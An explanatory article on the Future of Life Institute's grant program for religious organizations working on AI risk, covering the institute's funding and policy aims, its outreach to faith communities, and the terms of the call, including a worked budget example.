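# The Future of Life Institute's grants for religious groups working on AI risk

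## What the Future of Life Institute is and how the program unfolded

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In late 2025 it offered up to $1.5 million to religious organizations for projects on AI. By 23 May 2026 it had chosen sixteen projects across several continents, including some by Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu groups. The Dossier, an online publication, called the program an effort to recruit faith communities to a regulatory agenda.

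The program's central document is the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race*. A request for proposals, or call, is a public document in which a funder explains what it will pay for and how to apply.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at virtually all intellectual tasks. FLI's uses of the two terms overlap. Its call describes companies racing toward systems that are general-purpose, superhuman at most tasks and autonomous enough to erode human control, and elsewhere it uses "superhuman AGI" as another name for superintelligence. The "AGI race" in the title, which FLI objects to, is therefore a race to build AI that surpasses people, rather than AI about as good as a competent professional.

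In the call, FLI also asks applicants for red lines, which are uses or kinds of AI that a group declares unacceptable whatever their benefits. FLI's example comes from a letter that evangelical leaders sent to the US president in May 2025. They welcomed AI tools that help cure diseases but drew the line at "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

### The institute and its money

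According to the *Future of Life Institute* entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 by the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. All five are on the board today. FLI's *Our people* lists Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. Volunteers ran the organization at first, coordinated by Krakovna. It now has more than twenty full-time staff, according to FLI's *About us*, and offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington.

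Grantmaking is one of FLI's oldest activities. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, after which Elon Musk announced $10 million for research, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. FLI describes the result as the world's first academic grant program in AI safety. Later programs included one of $25 million on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). FLI has also written the Asilomar AI Principles for AI governance (2017), produced *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, and published an index in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety. It is probably best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and drew more than 30,000 signatures.

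Nearly all the money for this now comes from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a large holding of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. On its *Finances* page, FLI confirms the donor and the year, calls the gift "major" and "unconditional", and says that part of it serves as an endowment, but gives no amount. Outside figures vary, probably because they measure different things. InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks advocacy groups, values the donated cryptocurrency at $665.8 million in its profile *Future of Life Institute*. The crypto exchange BingX reports in *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* that the tokens later sold for around $500 million. Buterin had expected FLI to sell $10–25 million worth at most.

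Buterin has since said that he is no longer closely aligned with FLI. BingX reports that he objects to the group's shift from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy around AI. FLI says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and his public criticism also suggests that he doesn't control the organization.

Because of its endowment, FLI barely has to raise funds. An earlier version of its accounts page, which gave approximate and unaudited figures, lists $85,000 in donor income and $17 million in spending for 2024. In 2025 spending rose to $46.2 million, of which $26.7 million went to grants to charitable organizations, roughly three times the year before. The religious projects program is small by comparison. Its maximum of $1.5 million is less than 6% of what FLI gave away in 2025 and about a quarter of the $5.8 million it spent that year on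 media and outreach.

FLI says it takes no money from governments, big technology companies or companies trying to build AGI. Musk, who paid for the first grant program, now has an AI company, SpaceXAI, which FLI lists among those whose donations it refuses. Tallinn, who has given to FLI in the past, is the only donor with a say in policy. He votes as one of FLI's five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest rules as the others.

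### What FLI wants governments to do

FLI set out its policy in *Our Position on AI* (May 2024), and the call refers applicants to it to check whether their aims fit. The most far-reaching demand is a moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years. FLI would lift it after that only if developers can offer safety guarantees proportionate to the risks and a worldwide process of deliberation has produced consent. FLI also supports a pause on new training runs for the most advanced models, which it calls "frontier AI experiments", until adequate oversight and regulation exist. For AI more broadly, it asks for licensing, auditing, oversight and liability, and it advises lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations on how to get them.

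FLI's stated reasons are loss of control over AI systems, AI-enabled biological, nuclear or cyber catastrophe, political chaos, and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. It does not oppose all AI. It argues that people can get the vast majority of what they want from the technology, including medical advances, tutoring and relief from drudgery, without runaway general capabilities. But if the general abilities that make a system dangerous also make it useful in medicine, a long moratorium would sacrifice more of those benefits than FLI acknowledges.

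On 22 October 2025, some weeks before the religious call appeared, FLI released a much shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, FLI's newsletter of 1 November, reported that signatories wanted a prohibition until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly backs the project. This version drops the fixed 15-year term but keeps the requirement of public consent, which helps explain why FLI would spend money on reaching large groups of ordinary people. FLI has since counted 134,015 signatures.

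FLI also takes sides on particular laws. In *Wrapping up 2025*, its December newsletter, it announced the religious projects program and celebrated New York's RAISE Act. That law makes developers of the most advanced models describe how they handle safety and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of $1 million or more for violations. FLI also attacked a White House order against state AI laws. The order was a form of federal preemption, in which a national law or order stops US states from making their own rules. Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, called it "a gift for Silicon Valley oligarchs".

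It is fair to say that FLI has a "regulatory agenda", since it publishes one under its own name. That does not establish whether the grants enlist religious believers in that agenda.

### FLI and effective altruism

Effective altruism is a large source of money for AI safety, and people who distrust the field often ask whether a given group belongs to the movement. The movement's introduction, *Frequently asked questions and common objections*, describes it as a project to find the best ways to help others and a community of people who act on the findings. Many members accept longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now.

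In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI says it is "not affiliated" with either. No document shows a formal tie, but there are several informal ones. The EA Forum entry on FLI lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and worked closely with the movement, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. InfluenceWatch also lists funding from Founders Pledge, which it describes as an effective altruism group. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, edited the forum entry in December 2022, so at least one senior staff member cared how the movement's readers saw the organization.

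An opportunities board on the effective altruism movement's website listed the religious call as *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects*, under the headings "AI safety & policy" and "Building effective altruism". The board's operators, not FLI, publish the listing, and a notice on it attributes the text to AI. The listing suggests that somebody thought effective altruists might want to apply, but it is poor evidence that FLI meant the program to build their movement.

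The grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matter less to the institute than they once did, since together they come to under half a percent of what Buterin's tokens reportedly fetched. "Not affiliated" seems accurate of the institute today, but it leaves out a history of shared funders and concerns that a religious partner might reasonably want to know about.

### From the call to the results

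The dates below come from FLI's own pages, except the last, which comes from *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit* (2026), by the Christian news organization WORLD.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | FLI announces the call in its monthly newsletter |
| 2 February 2026 | Applications close at 11:59 pm Eastern Time |
| May 2026 | FLI plans to make all its decisions and notify applicants |
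| 23 May 2026 | By this date the program page shows the status "Completed" and summaries of sixteen projects |
| 16 September 2026 | WORLD reports that The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website among the sixteen, has confirmed its grant |

The deadline is the best documented of these dates. It appears in FLI's call, on the effective altruism board, and in a funding notice from the Technion, an Israeli university, titled *Religious projects (including research) tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race*.

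The opening date is harder to establish because the call is undated. It refers to a recent joint statement on AI ethics. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that such a statement was signed in Rome on 23 October 2025. If, as seems likely, the call means that statement, FLI finished writing the call after that day. In its 1 November newsletter, FLI advertised two sets of fellowships, a creative contest and three job openings, but did not mention religious grants. The program probably opened later, since it would be odd for FLI to leave out a $1.5 million program that was already taking applications.

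The Future of Life Institute's next newsletter issue, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), is dated 1 December. Its list of contents doesn't mention the call, but this is weak evidence that the program hadn't opened, because FLI also left the call out of the December issue's list of contents. FLI announced it further down in that issue, calling it "new" and giving the February deadline. The program therefore opened between the start of November and the end of December 2025, probably in December. Anyone who learned of it from the newsletter had between one and two months to apply.

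Some accounts wrongly date the launch to April 2026. By then the call had been public for at least three months and applications had been closed for about two. FLI planned to make its decisions in May, so none of the program's known steps fell in April. The source of the error is unclear, but a writer who found the page in April may have mistaken it for a new announcement.

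## Why the institute turned to religious groups

FLI had worked with religious groups for about a year and a half before it announced the religious projects program. It gives its reasons in several places, including the call, a project page, and essays and interviews by its staff. Put together, they amount to this argument:

1. A few companies, led mostly by secular people, are making decisions about AI that will affect everyone.
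2. Religious bodies have the moral authority and the reach to influence those decisions.
3. Their leaders mostly know too little about AI to use that influence.
4. Money for education and organizing would therefore give religious communities a voice.

FLI argues at some length that a small secular group is in charge of AI. It offers much less support for its claims about religious influence and religious leaders' ignorance of AI, and it largely assumes that grants will give religious groups a voice.

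### How well the argument holds up

In its call, the Future of Life Institute writes that "small, largely secular groups in the US and China" hold the power over AI systems. On a project page, *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, it contrasts these groups with the roughly 84% of people worldwide who follow a traditional religion, and whose views it considers largely missing from strategic discussions of AI.

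A handful of companies clearly make the main decisions, but the claim that their beliefs are unusual rests on examples. William Jones, who leads FLI's work with religious groups, collects several in *God, Humanity and AI* (2025). The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church to worship superintelligence. The computer scientist Richard Sutton is open to a "successor species" replacing humans, and the investor Peter Thiel recently seemed unsure whether he wanted the human race to endure. None of the three runs a leading AI company, so the examples are better evidence that such ideas circulate in Silicon Valley than that they guide what the companies build.

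The 84% figure counts people who have a religion, but it doesn't measure their views on AI, which can differ even among people who share a religion. FLI seems to recognize this, since its call offers money for polls of religious opinion on the subject.

FLI also appeals to believers' own interests. It asks how communities can keep the freedom to live by their convictions, including the freedom to refuse a technology, when a small elite controls AI. Jones also worries about chatbots that churches adapt to their own doctrine. The company that built the underlying model did most of the training without that doctrine, and the product may slowly change what members care about. These concerns give religious groups a reason to act even if they doubt superintelligence is near.

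The closest FLI comes to evidence that religion can stop a technology is a remark Max Tegmark made about human cloning at a Vatican forum in October 2024, according to Catholic News Service. Tegmark said that people could have made a great deal of money from cloning, but that the Catholic Church opposed it and it is now illegal everywhere. He wanted the church to push for a pause on AGI and superintelligence in the same way. The example is weaker than it sounds, because many scientists and governments had their own objections to cloning and it is unclear how much the church contributed. Cloning also had no large industry depending on it. The claim about religious groups' reach is easier to accept, because congregations meet regularly and already have leaders and national bodies.

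FLI says in the call that religious leaders are "largely under-informed and unequipped" on AI, but cites no survey. It may well be right about local clergy, but the claim looks doubtful for the leaders of large churches. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023, and the Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on AI, in January 2025. In an interview with Vatican News, *AI companies aim 'not to help workers, but to replace them'* (2026), Jones said that members of other faiths had told him they wished they had their own version of the note.

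FLI's money will produce a religious voice that serves its aims only if training leads religious leaders to act and they then ask for something close to what FLI wants. Jones's account casts some doubt on the importance of training. He told Vatican News that American religious writers were drawn to AI in 2025 mainly by the suicides of teenagers who had been talking to chatbots. News reports rather than courses drew their attention, though a pastor alarmed by the news may be more willing to take a course. FLI's earlier projects give some idea of what religious leaders ask for.

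### Workshops and staff

FLI's religions project began with essays and small discussions. In May 2024 FLI published a guest post on a Hindu view of AI, and by January 2025 it had published Catholic, Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist ones. In July 2024 it held a workshop at Jesus College, Cambridge, for Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu thinkers. Later that month Jones led a session with AI and Faith at the Museum of the Bible in Washington, where Christian and Jewish computer scientists, academics and Bible translators discussed how American churches could play a larger part in debates on AI. AI and Faith has since worked on teaching materials for clergy with FLI's support.

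The next meetings involved people with more institutional power. In November 2024, leaders of the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a national Muslim body, met in Abuja. The council's Institute of Church and Society organized the consultation with FLI's support, according to the Nigerian Tribune. Participants agreed that religious leaders should help steer the country's use of AI through education and governance.

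Nigeria is the best example of FLI's argument holding up in practice, at least in part. The meeting led the two bodies to form the Nigeria Religious Coalition on Artificial Intelligence by May 2026. *Religious coalition on AI sets AGI agenda for FG* (Oboh, 2026) reports that the coalition, again with FLI's support, called for rules on AI and a role in carrying out the national AI strategy. Press coverage of these demands does not mean the government will accept them.

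FLI repeated the approach elsewhere in 2025. In July the All Africa Conference of Churches brought twenty-five bishops and archbishops to Nairobi, where Jones led sessions on the AGI race and African society. In September FLI worked with the All World Gayatri Parivar, a Hindu spiritual movement, on an event in Haridwar, India, which the speaker of the lower house of parliament attended. In November Latter-day Saint scholars and leaders met in Salt Lake City through Organized Intelligence, a new initiative that FLI supports.

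Two staff members do most of the public work. Jones is an associate in FLI's Futures Program, according to his staff profile, *William Jones*. Brian Boyd, a Catholic scholar who once taught business ethics in New Orleans, is the US faith liaison. According to his profile, *Brian J. A. Boyd*, he supports American religious communities as they respond to AI. In an interview with Camosy, *One theologian's work on a Catholic approach to AI*, Boyd said that he travels most weeks and that his role is to listen to religious communities, learn from them and serve as a resource. He also works with academics and religious leaders on guidance that sets out what they have in common.

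Boyd said he wished FLI had had ten times the money for the proposals it received. That suggests demand among religious groups, at least for the funding.

The team has continued to hold events since the call closed. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a gathering the team convened in Washington in June 2026, where religious leaders, computer scientists and policy specialists discussed *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching) on AI.

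### The evangelical letter to President Trump

On 21 May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, released the open letter to President Trump that FLI later quoted in its call. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign, that Rodriguez had spoken at the 2017 inauguration, and that FLI representatives shared the letter with journalists.

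The letter launched at a conference at the Catholic University of America in Washington, where Tegmark and Moore spoke on a panel that Jones moderated. FLI hosts the letter on its website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), with a form for adding signatures. The letter does not mention FLI.

FLI therefore publicized the letter and probably helped to plan its release. It is unclear whether anyone at FLI helped to write it, but the content suggests that Moore and his colleagues had the final word. They asked Trump to set up an advisory council that included ethicists and people of faith. They also wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow, and said of the AI race, "There is no alternative. We must win." FLI, by contrast, wants to stop that race. Moore told The Christian Post (*Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*) that he was "both an AI accelerationist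 and also an AI alarmist", and complained that "paranoid" policy had held back nuclear power in the United States for 30 years.

In the call, FLI quotes only the letter's sentence on uncontrollable machines and curing diseases. Anyone who knew the letter only from the call would think it closer to FLI's position than it is.

The letter is also a rough measure of how far religious reach extends. Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders among the first signatories, and FLI's page now lists 32 names. They include the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, but also private individuals, one of whom signed as "Christian and father". Thirty-two is a small number for a letter open to any Christian leader, though the signatories' standing may matter more to a president.

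### The Vatican appeal of September 2025

FLI found much closer agreement that September in a working group at the Vatican where AI researchers were prominent. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, assembled the group on the 12th, during a week of events on human fraternity. It included Tegmark and three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

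The group produced *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders with eleven principles and red lines. Its members described themselves as an independent roundtable of experts, technology leaders, thought leaders and scholars. The appeal set two conditions for superintelligence, scientific consensus and public consent, which FLI also included in its Statement on Superintelligence the following month.

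Tegmark signed the appeal, according to FLI's newsletter *AI at the Vatican*. FLI then cited the appeal and the evangelical letter in its call to show religious applicants what red lines look like. One of the two examples was therefore partly the work of FLI's own chair. The appeal is addressed to the pope, and the group that wrote it met at the Vatican, but that does not make it a statement of Catholic teaching.

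### Whether faith leaders sway legislators

Some AI safety advocates say that religious leaders have particular influence in Congress. Chris MacKenzie, a vice president at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies for AI rules, told Chow (2025, *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*) that some members of Congress, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith". MacKenzie said that faith leaders therefore "have a real impact" when they speak to those members.

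The main example is a letter of 24 November 2025 in which 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to put federal preemption of state AI laws into the annual defense bill. The Word & Wisdom coalition (2025) and its co-signatories argued that preemption would shut communities of faith, local lawmakers and civil society out of decisions about AI in schools, courts, hospitals and homes. They said they would support a strong federal framework that protected children and workers and left states free to act. The signatories included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the founder of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel, and more than a dozen rabbis.

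MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* credits the Word & Wisdom coalition with leading the effort, and FLI does not appear among the organizers. However, at least two signatories had links to FLI. Medlir Mema signed as a senior fellow of Organized Intelligence, the initiative that FLI supports, and David Zvi Kalman had written the Jewish guest essay for FLI's project in 2024.

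The letter's effect is doubtful. State lawmakers sent Congress a separate letter on the same day, and polling by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that Americans opposed the measure by three to one, so any member who voted against preemption had reasons besides the letter. In any case, the White House issued its own order against state AI laws the following month.

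An earlier campaign looks more like a success. In June 2025 the Logos & Sofia Coalition (2025) sent a letter with much of the same wording opposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate then rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Jones gives faith groups part of the credit, along with labor groups, child-policy groups, AI safety advocates and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. But the margin suggests that opposition was too broad for any one group to have decided the vote.

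The Faith Family Technology network is a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders. According to Chow, its members formed a working group that shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Helping to draft a bill is better evidence of influence than signing a letter, because it affects the bill's wording.

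These campaigns concerned children, workers and the rights of states, and the 43 leaders told Congress that their aim was not "to halt progress". The difficulty for FLI is that these leaders may have some influence over AI policy without wanting to use it for a moratorium on superintelligence.

### The AI companies' own meetings with faith leaders

While FLI was choosing its grantees, AI companies were courting some of the same communities. In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The guests included the World Council of Churches, the Sikh Coalition and the New York Board of Rabbis, according to International Business Times UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*.

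The organizer, the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, is expected to hold further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a partner in the initiative, hopes it will produce a set of principles that companies agree to follow. She said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* that "regulation can't keep up with this," whereas FLI wants legislation.

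Anthropic has been the most active of the companies, at least in public. It took advice from religious and ethics leaders on the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The same month, its co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the Vatican launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* and called for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" (Fortune, 2026). The Vatican included Anthropic in a decade-long effort to talk with Silicon Valley, according to PBS.

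These meetings weaken FLI's claim that religious views are largely absent from AI discussions, a claim that was easier to defend in 2024. But FLI wants religious groups to have a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence, which is different from advising a company on how its chatbot should behave.

People who have attended the companies' meetings often leave impressed. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Fauria that Anthropic engaged with religion more rigorously than other technology companies she had dealt with. Its staff explained their models in lay terms, and the guests then asked questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot to learn to read.

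Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press that the effort is a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said that talk of making AI ethical skips over whether companies should be building these systems at all, a complaint close to FLI's own.

Some scholars worry instead that AI companies will misrepresent religious traditions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. The anthropologist Webb Keane told Fauria that treating religion as a source of moral rules favors scriptural faiths such as Christianity, Judaism and Islam and distorts others. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that mixing traditions will make sense of none of them. Anthropic says it doesn't want to align Claude with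 any one tradition. That answers the charge of favoritism but not Carozza's objection to combining traditions. Keane's criticism is also relevant to FLI, which asks applicants of every religion to state their moral principles as red lines.

Boyd's view falls between the supporters' and the critics'. "There's some aspect of PR to it," he told the Associated Press, but he also thought the companies were belatedly recognizing a moral obligation, and he saw "an earnest questioning" in some of their staff. In a personal capacity, he helped with a brief that Catholic scholars filed in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War, which had labeled the company a security risk after a dispute over military uses of its AI. He was then invited to a meeting of faith leaders at Anthropic.

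Boyd told Camosy that senior employees at Anthropic welcomed criticism and prayed with their guests, and that he believed in their good will. He still called Anthropic "a corporation, not a hero". Boyd has an interest in saying so because he works for a group that campaigns against the AGI race, but he had just taken the company's side in court. Anthropic admits that competition and limited time push it toward compromises, and Boyd doubts that good intentions can withstand that pressure.

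## The terms of the call and how applications were judged

FLI offered grants for two kinds of work, which it called streams. In the first, applicants would educate and engage a particular religious group, such as the clergy of one denomination. In the second, they would organize ordinary believers and help them "make their voices heard" on AI. Many projects could fit both streams.

FLI seems to have adapted this design from its earlier program, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, which closed to applicants in February 2025. That program offered up to $5 million for the same two kinds of work among stakeholder groups and the general public, with likely grants of $100,000 to $500,000. For religious groups, FLI lowered the minimum to $30,000, which made the grants more accessible to smaller organizations.

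In both streams, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to "grow and deepen the movement" for a future in which advanced AI serves people as a tool instead of replacing them. Applicants could spend the money on community organizers, events, social media campaigns, research, tools for activism or a new religious organization. They could not spend it on lobbying, political candidates or causes unrelated to AI. FLI wanted some of the academic research to "educate and activate" the communities it studied, which is more than most academic funders ask.

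### The eight themes

FLI listed eight themes that projects "may do well to address". They were suggestions, and an applicant could choose among them:

- Goals: how religions should respond to the plans of Silicon Valley's leaders, including the wish to create an AI god or to merge people with machines.
- Replacement and extinction: what religious traditions teach about handing vital decisions to machines, and how believers should respond to the possible end of humanity.
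- Religious liberty: how believers can keep the freedom to live by their convictions.
- Representation of views: what religious communities think about AI, and how to make developers and governments take notice.
- Labor: what mass unemployment would do to family life, communities of faith and the dignity of work.
- Positive futures: what future religious groups want, and how they can work toward it.
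- Protection of the vulnerable: how to protect young, weak and lonely people from manipulative chatbots.
- Communities: how religious services and meetings can give people the relationships that AI companions imitate.

Only the first two themes deal mainly with superintelligence and the people who want to build it. An applicant worried about teenagers and chatbots, or about parishioners losing their jobs, could write a proposal on one of FLI's themes without discussing human extinction.

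FLI built its own views into many of the call's questions. Under labor, for example, it asks about the moral consequences of "depriving individuals of the dignity of work". A scholar who expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys would have to dispute the question's premise before answering it.

### Who could apply and what they had to send

Universities, seminaries, denominational bodies, religious publications and faith charities could apply, as could religious projects inside other non-profits. As examples of scope, FLI gave one Christian denomination in one American state and Muslim engagement across the Gulf states. The call also reached secular research offices, including the one at Rowan University, a public university in New Jersey, which listed it in a funding newsletter.

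FLI pays institutions, which pass the money to the people doing the work. An applicant without a non-profit institution could use a fiscal sponsor, an established non-profit that receives and administers a grant on someone else's behalf. Sponsors usually charge a fee, and FLI did not say whether the fee counted toward its limit on overhead.

Applicants could come from any country but had to write in English. FLI promised not to penalize non-native speakers as long as their proposals were clear. Before paying a foreign organization, it would check for sanctions and seek an equivalency determination, a finding that the organization is equivalent to a US charity. According to FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), its first grant program required foreign institutions to supply their founding law or charter and a list of key staff and board members. FLI probably wanted similar information from the foreign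 winners in 2026.

The application consisted of:

- a project summary, an impact statement and a statement of track record, each of at most 200 words;
- a project description of at most eight single-spaced pages, with references on top;
- a detailed budget for the whole life of the project, with reasons for the costs;
- CVs for all senior staff;
- contact details, the religious or denominational focus, and the name of the tax-exempt body that would receive the money.

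Applicants had to describe what they would do, when, and who would be responsible for each part. A grants officer "or equivalent" had to draft or review the budget, which is routine at a university but harder for a congregation that relies on volunteers.

In 2015 FLI screened short initial proposals and invited only some applicants to write full ones. The religious call had a single stage, so everyone had to prepare a full application. Boyd wished for ten times the money, so most applicants probably did that work without getting a grant. A funder that expects many applications from small organizations could spare them much of this effort by asking for a one-page outline first.

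### How much money, and for how long

Grants could range from $30,000 to $300,000. FLI expected most requests to be for about $100,000–150,000, and at that size the $1.5 million would pay for ten to fifteen projects. The range seems to cover a whole project rather than each year, since FLI gives it when asking for a budget over the life of the award.

Projects could last up to three years, but FLI would formally award only the first year's funding at the start. Funding for later years would depend on timely reports, satisfactory progress and FLI's discretion.

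FLI has warned grantees before that renewal is not automatic. In its 2015 program, it described the annual report as "not pro-forma" and expected reviewers to end some grants, cut others and increase a few. If FLI treats the religious grants the same way, a grantee would be unwise to promise anyone a second year's salary based on the first award.

FLI could pay a grant directly, through a funding partner, or through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants.

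### A worked budget

Overhead is the share of an organization's general costs, such as accounting, rent and insurance, that it charges to a project. FLI capped overhead at 15% but did not say what the 15% was a percentage of. Its 2015 rules also left this out. The Kavli Foundation, which funds scientific research, avoids the ambiguity in its *Indirect Rate Policy* by setting the limit at 15% of direct project expenses.

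Suppose a church network wants $120,000 for one year. It plans to pay a coordinator $60,000, hold four training days for pastors at $7,000 each, and spend the rest on study materials and overhead. If the 15% limit on overhead applies to direct costs, the full request is 1.15 times those costs, so the network divides $120,000 by 1.15 to find them. If the limit applies to the total, overhead is 15% of $120,000.

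| Item | 15% of direct costs | 15% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Four training days | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Study materials | $16,348 | $14,000 |
| All direct costs | $104,348 | $102,000 |
| Overhead | $15,652 | $18,000 |
| Total request | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The $2,348 difference comes out of the study materials in this budget. The first version is safer because its overhead, about 13% of the total, is within the limit on either reading. In the second version, overhead is 17.6% of direct costs, which would break the rule if FLI meant direct costs. Overhead rates on US grants usually apply to direct costs, but an applicant with a tight budget had good reason to ask FLI which it meant.

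### Results within a year

FLI gave priority to projects that could show impact within one year, because AI is developing quickly. This helped groups that already had an audience and something ready to run, such as a podcast, a training course or an annual conference.

Slower kinds of religious work were at a disadvantage. A church whose governing assembly meets every few years may be unable to adopt a position on AI in time, and a serious work of theology can take longer than a year to write. If FLI is right about the pace of AI, a three-year study might come too late to matter. But a group that works quickly has less time to find out what its community thinks before it publishes moral limits in that community's name.

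### Red lines

FLI required every proposal to identify moral principles in the form of red lines, but said it was "obviously up to each group to decide what their red lines are". It encouraged applicants who considered some future uses of AI totally unacceptable to name them in the proposal and make the red lines more precise during the project, so the proposal needed only a first version.

The call required applicants to include red lines, but the list of required documents has no separate entry for them. Applicants had to fit them into the eight-page description or one of the short statements, and anyone working only from the list could have missed the requirement.

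FLI gave its two examples alongside this clause. It quoted the evangelical letter's sentence on uncontrollable machines and mentioned the appeal to Pope Leo XIV without quoting it.

The appeal gives a much wider choice of red lines. In *Fraternity in the age of AI*, the Vatican working group wanted to keep AI from making life-or-death decisions in war, policing, border control, health care and the courts. It also opposed legal personhood for AI systems and the use of AI for social scoring or unwarranted mass surveillance. Some of its other principles, such as managing energy and water responsibly, are closer to goals than to red lines. The group also called for a binding international treaty and an oversight body with enforcement powers.

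Both examples nevertheless reject superhuman AI that people cannot control. The Future of Life Institute also writes in the call that religious bodies need to draw red lines "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable", so applicants could easily have guessed that it most wanted to see a red line against such systems.

A group could still have met the requirement, as FLI worded it, with a very different red line, such as a ban on chatbots that hear confessions. The requirement was a real obstacle only for groups that object to setting any red lines, for example because they would rather judge each use of AI by its circumstances.

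### "To assess alignment"

FLI also referred applicants to its published position on AI "to assess alignment". Here the word means agreement between an applicant's aims and FLI's. (In AI research, it usually means making AI systems do what people intend.)

It is unclear how much this agreement counted. FLI did not list it among the criteria for judging proposals, so the pointer may have been meant to save unsuitable applicants the trouble of applying. But "relevance" was one of the criteria, and a reviewer could easily have taken it to mean relevance to FLI's goals.

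A religious group can easily share much of the Future of Life Institute's position. A group working on job losses or companion chatbots, for example, could agree that AI should help people rather than replace them, and still have no view on a moratorium.

FLI's choice of examples also suggests that it tolerated some disagreement. It held up the evangelical letter as a model even though the signatories wanted America to win the AI race.

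FLI had pointed applicants to its views before. In 2015 it told AI researchers that an open letter signed by its founders summed up its position, and that the grant program served the letter's goals. Funders commonly explain what they want, but FLI could have said whether disagreeing would lower an applicant's score. That would have helped applicants and anyone now asking whether the terms steered them.

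### How reviewers judged the proposals

FLI promised a competitive process in which experts would review proposals confidentially. They would judge each one on its relevance and expected impact, with priority for impact within a year. FLI published no weights for these criteria, so applicants could not tell whether a highly relevant project with slow results would rank above a less relevant one with quick results.

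The instructions for the impact statement give some idea of what FLI meant by impact. Applicants had to describe how their project would support religious leaders in "providing moral leadership on AI and steering towards wiser futures". An applicant whose project produced new knowledge but reached no leaders would have struggled to answer.

FLI did not name the reviewers or describe their expertise in the call. It has long kept reviewers' names private, a common practice that makes it easier for them to be frank. In 2015, however, it did disclose their fields. The reviewers were specialists in AI, law and economics, most of them professors, and a panel used their reviews to rank the proposals.

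The reviewers' mix of expertise matters a great deal for religious projects. An AI policy specialist might see little relevance in a study of Orthodox teaching on the human person, and a theologian might find a social media campaign shallow. A list of the reviewers' fields and religious traditions would have shown applicants whether anyone on the panel was likely to understand their work, without identifying any of the reviewers.

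The 2015 rules also said that FLI would not fund applicants who were "fishing for money" by presenting existing work as something new to suit the program. The religious call had no such warning, though the temptation to do this was probably stronger in 2026, since the one-year rule favored groups with work already under way. Reviewers would have had to decide whether podcasters who added a few episodes on AI were responding to a new need or just trying to get a grant.

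### How other funders set their terms

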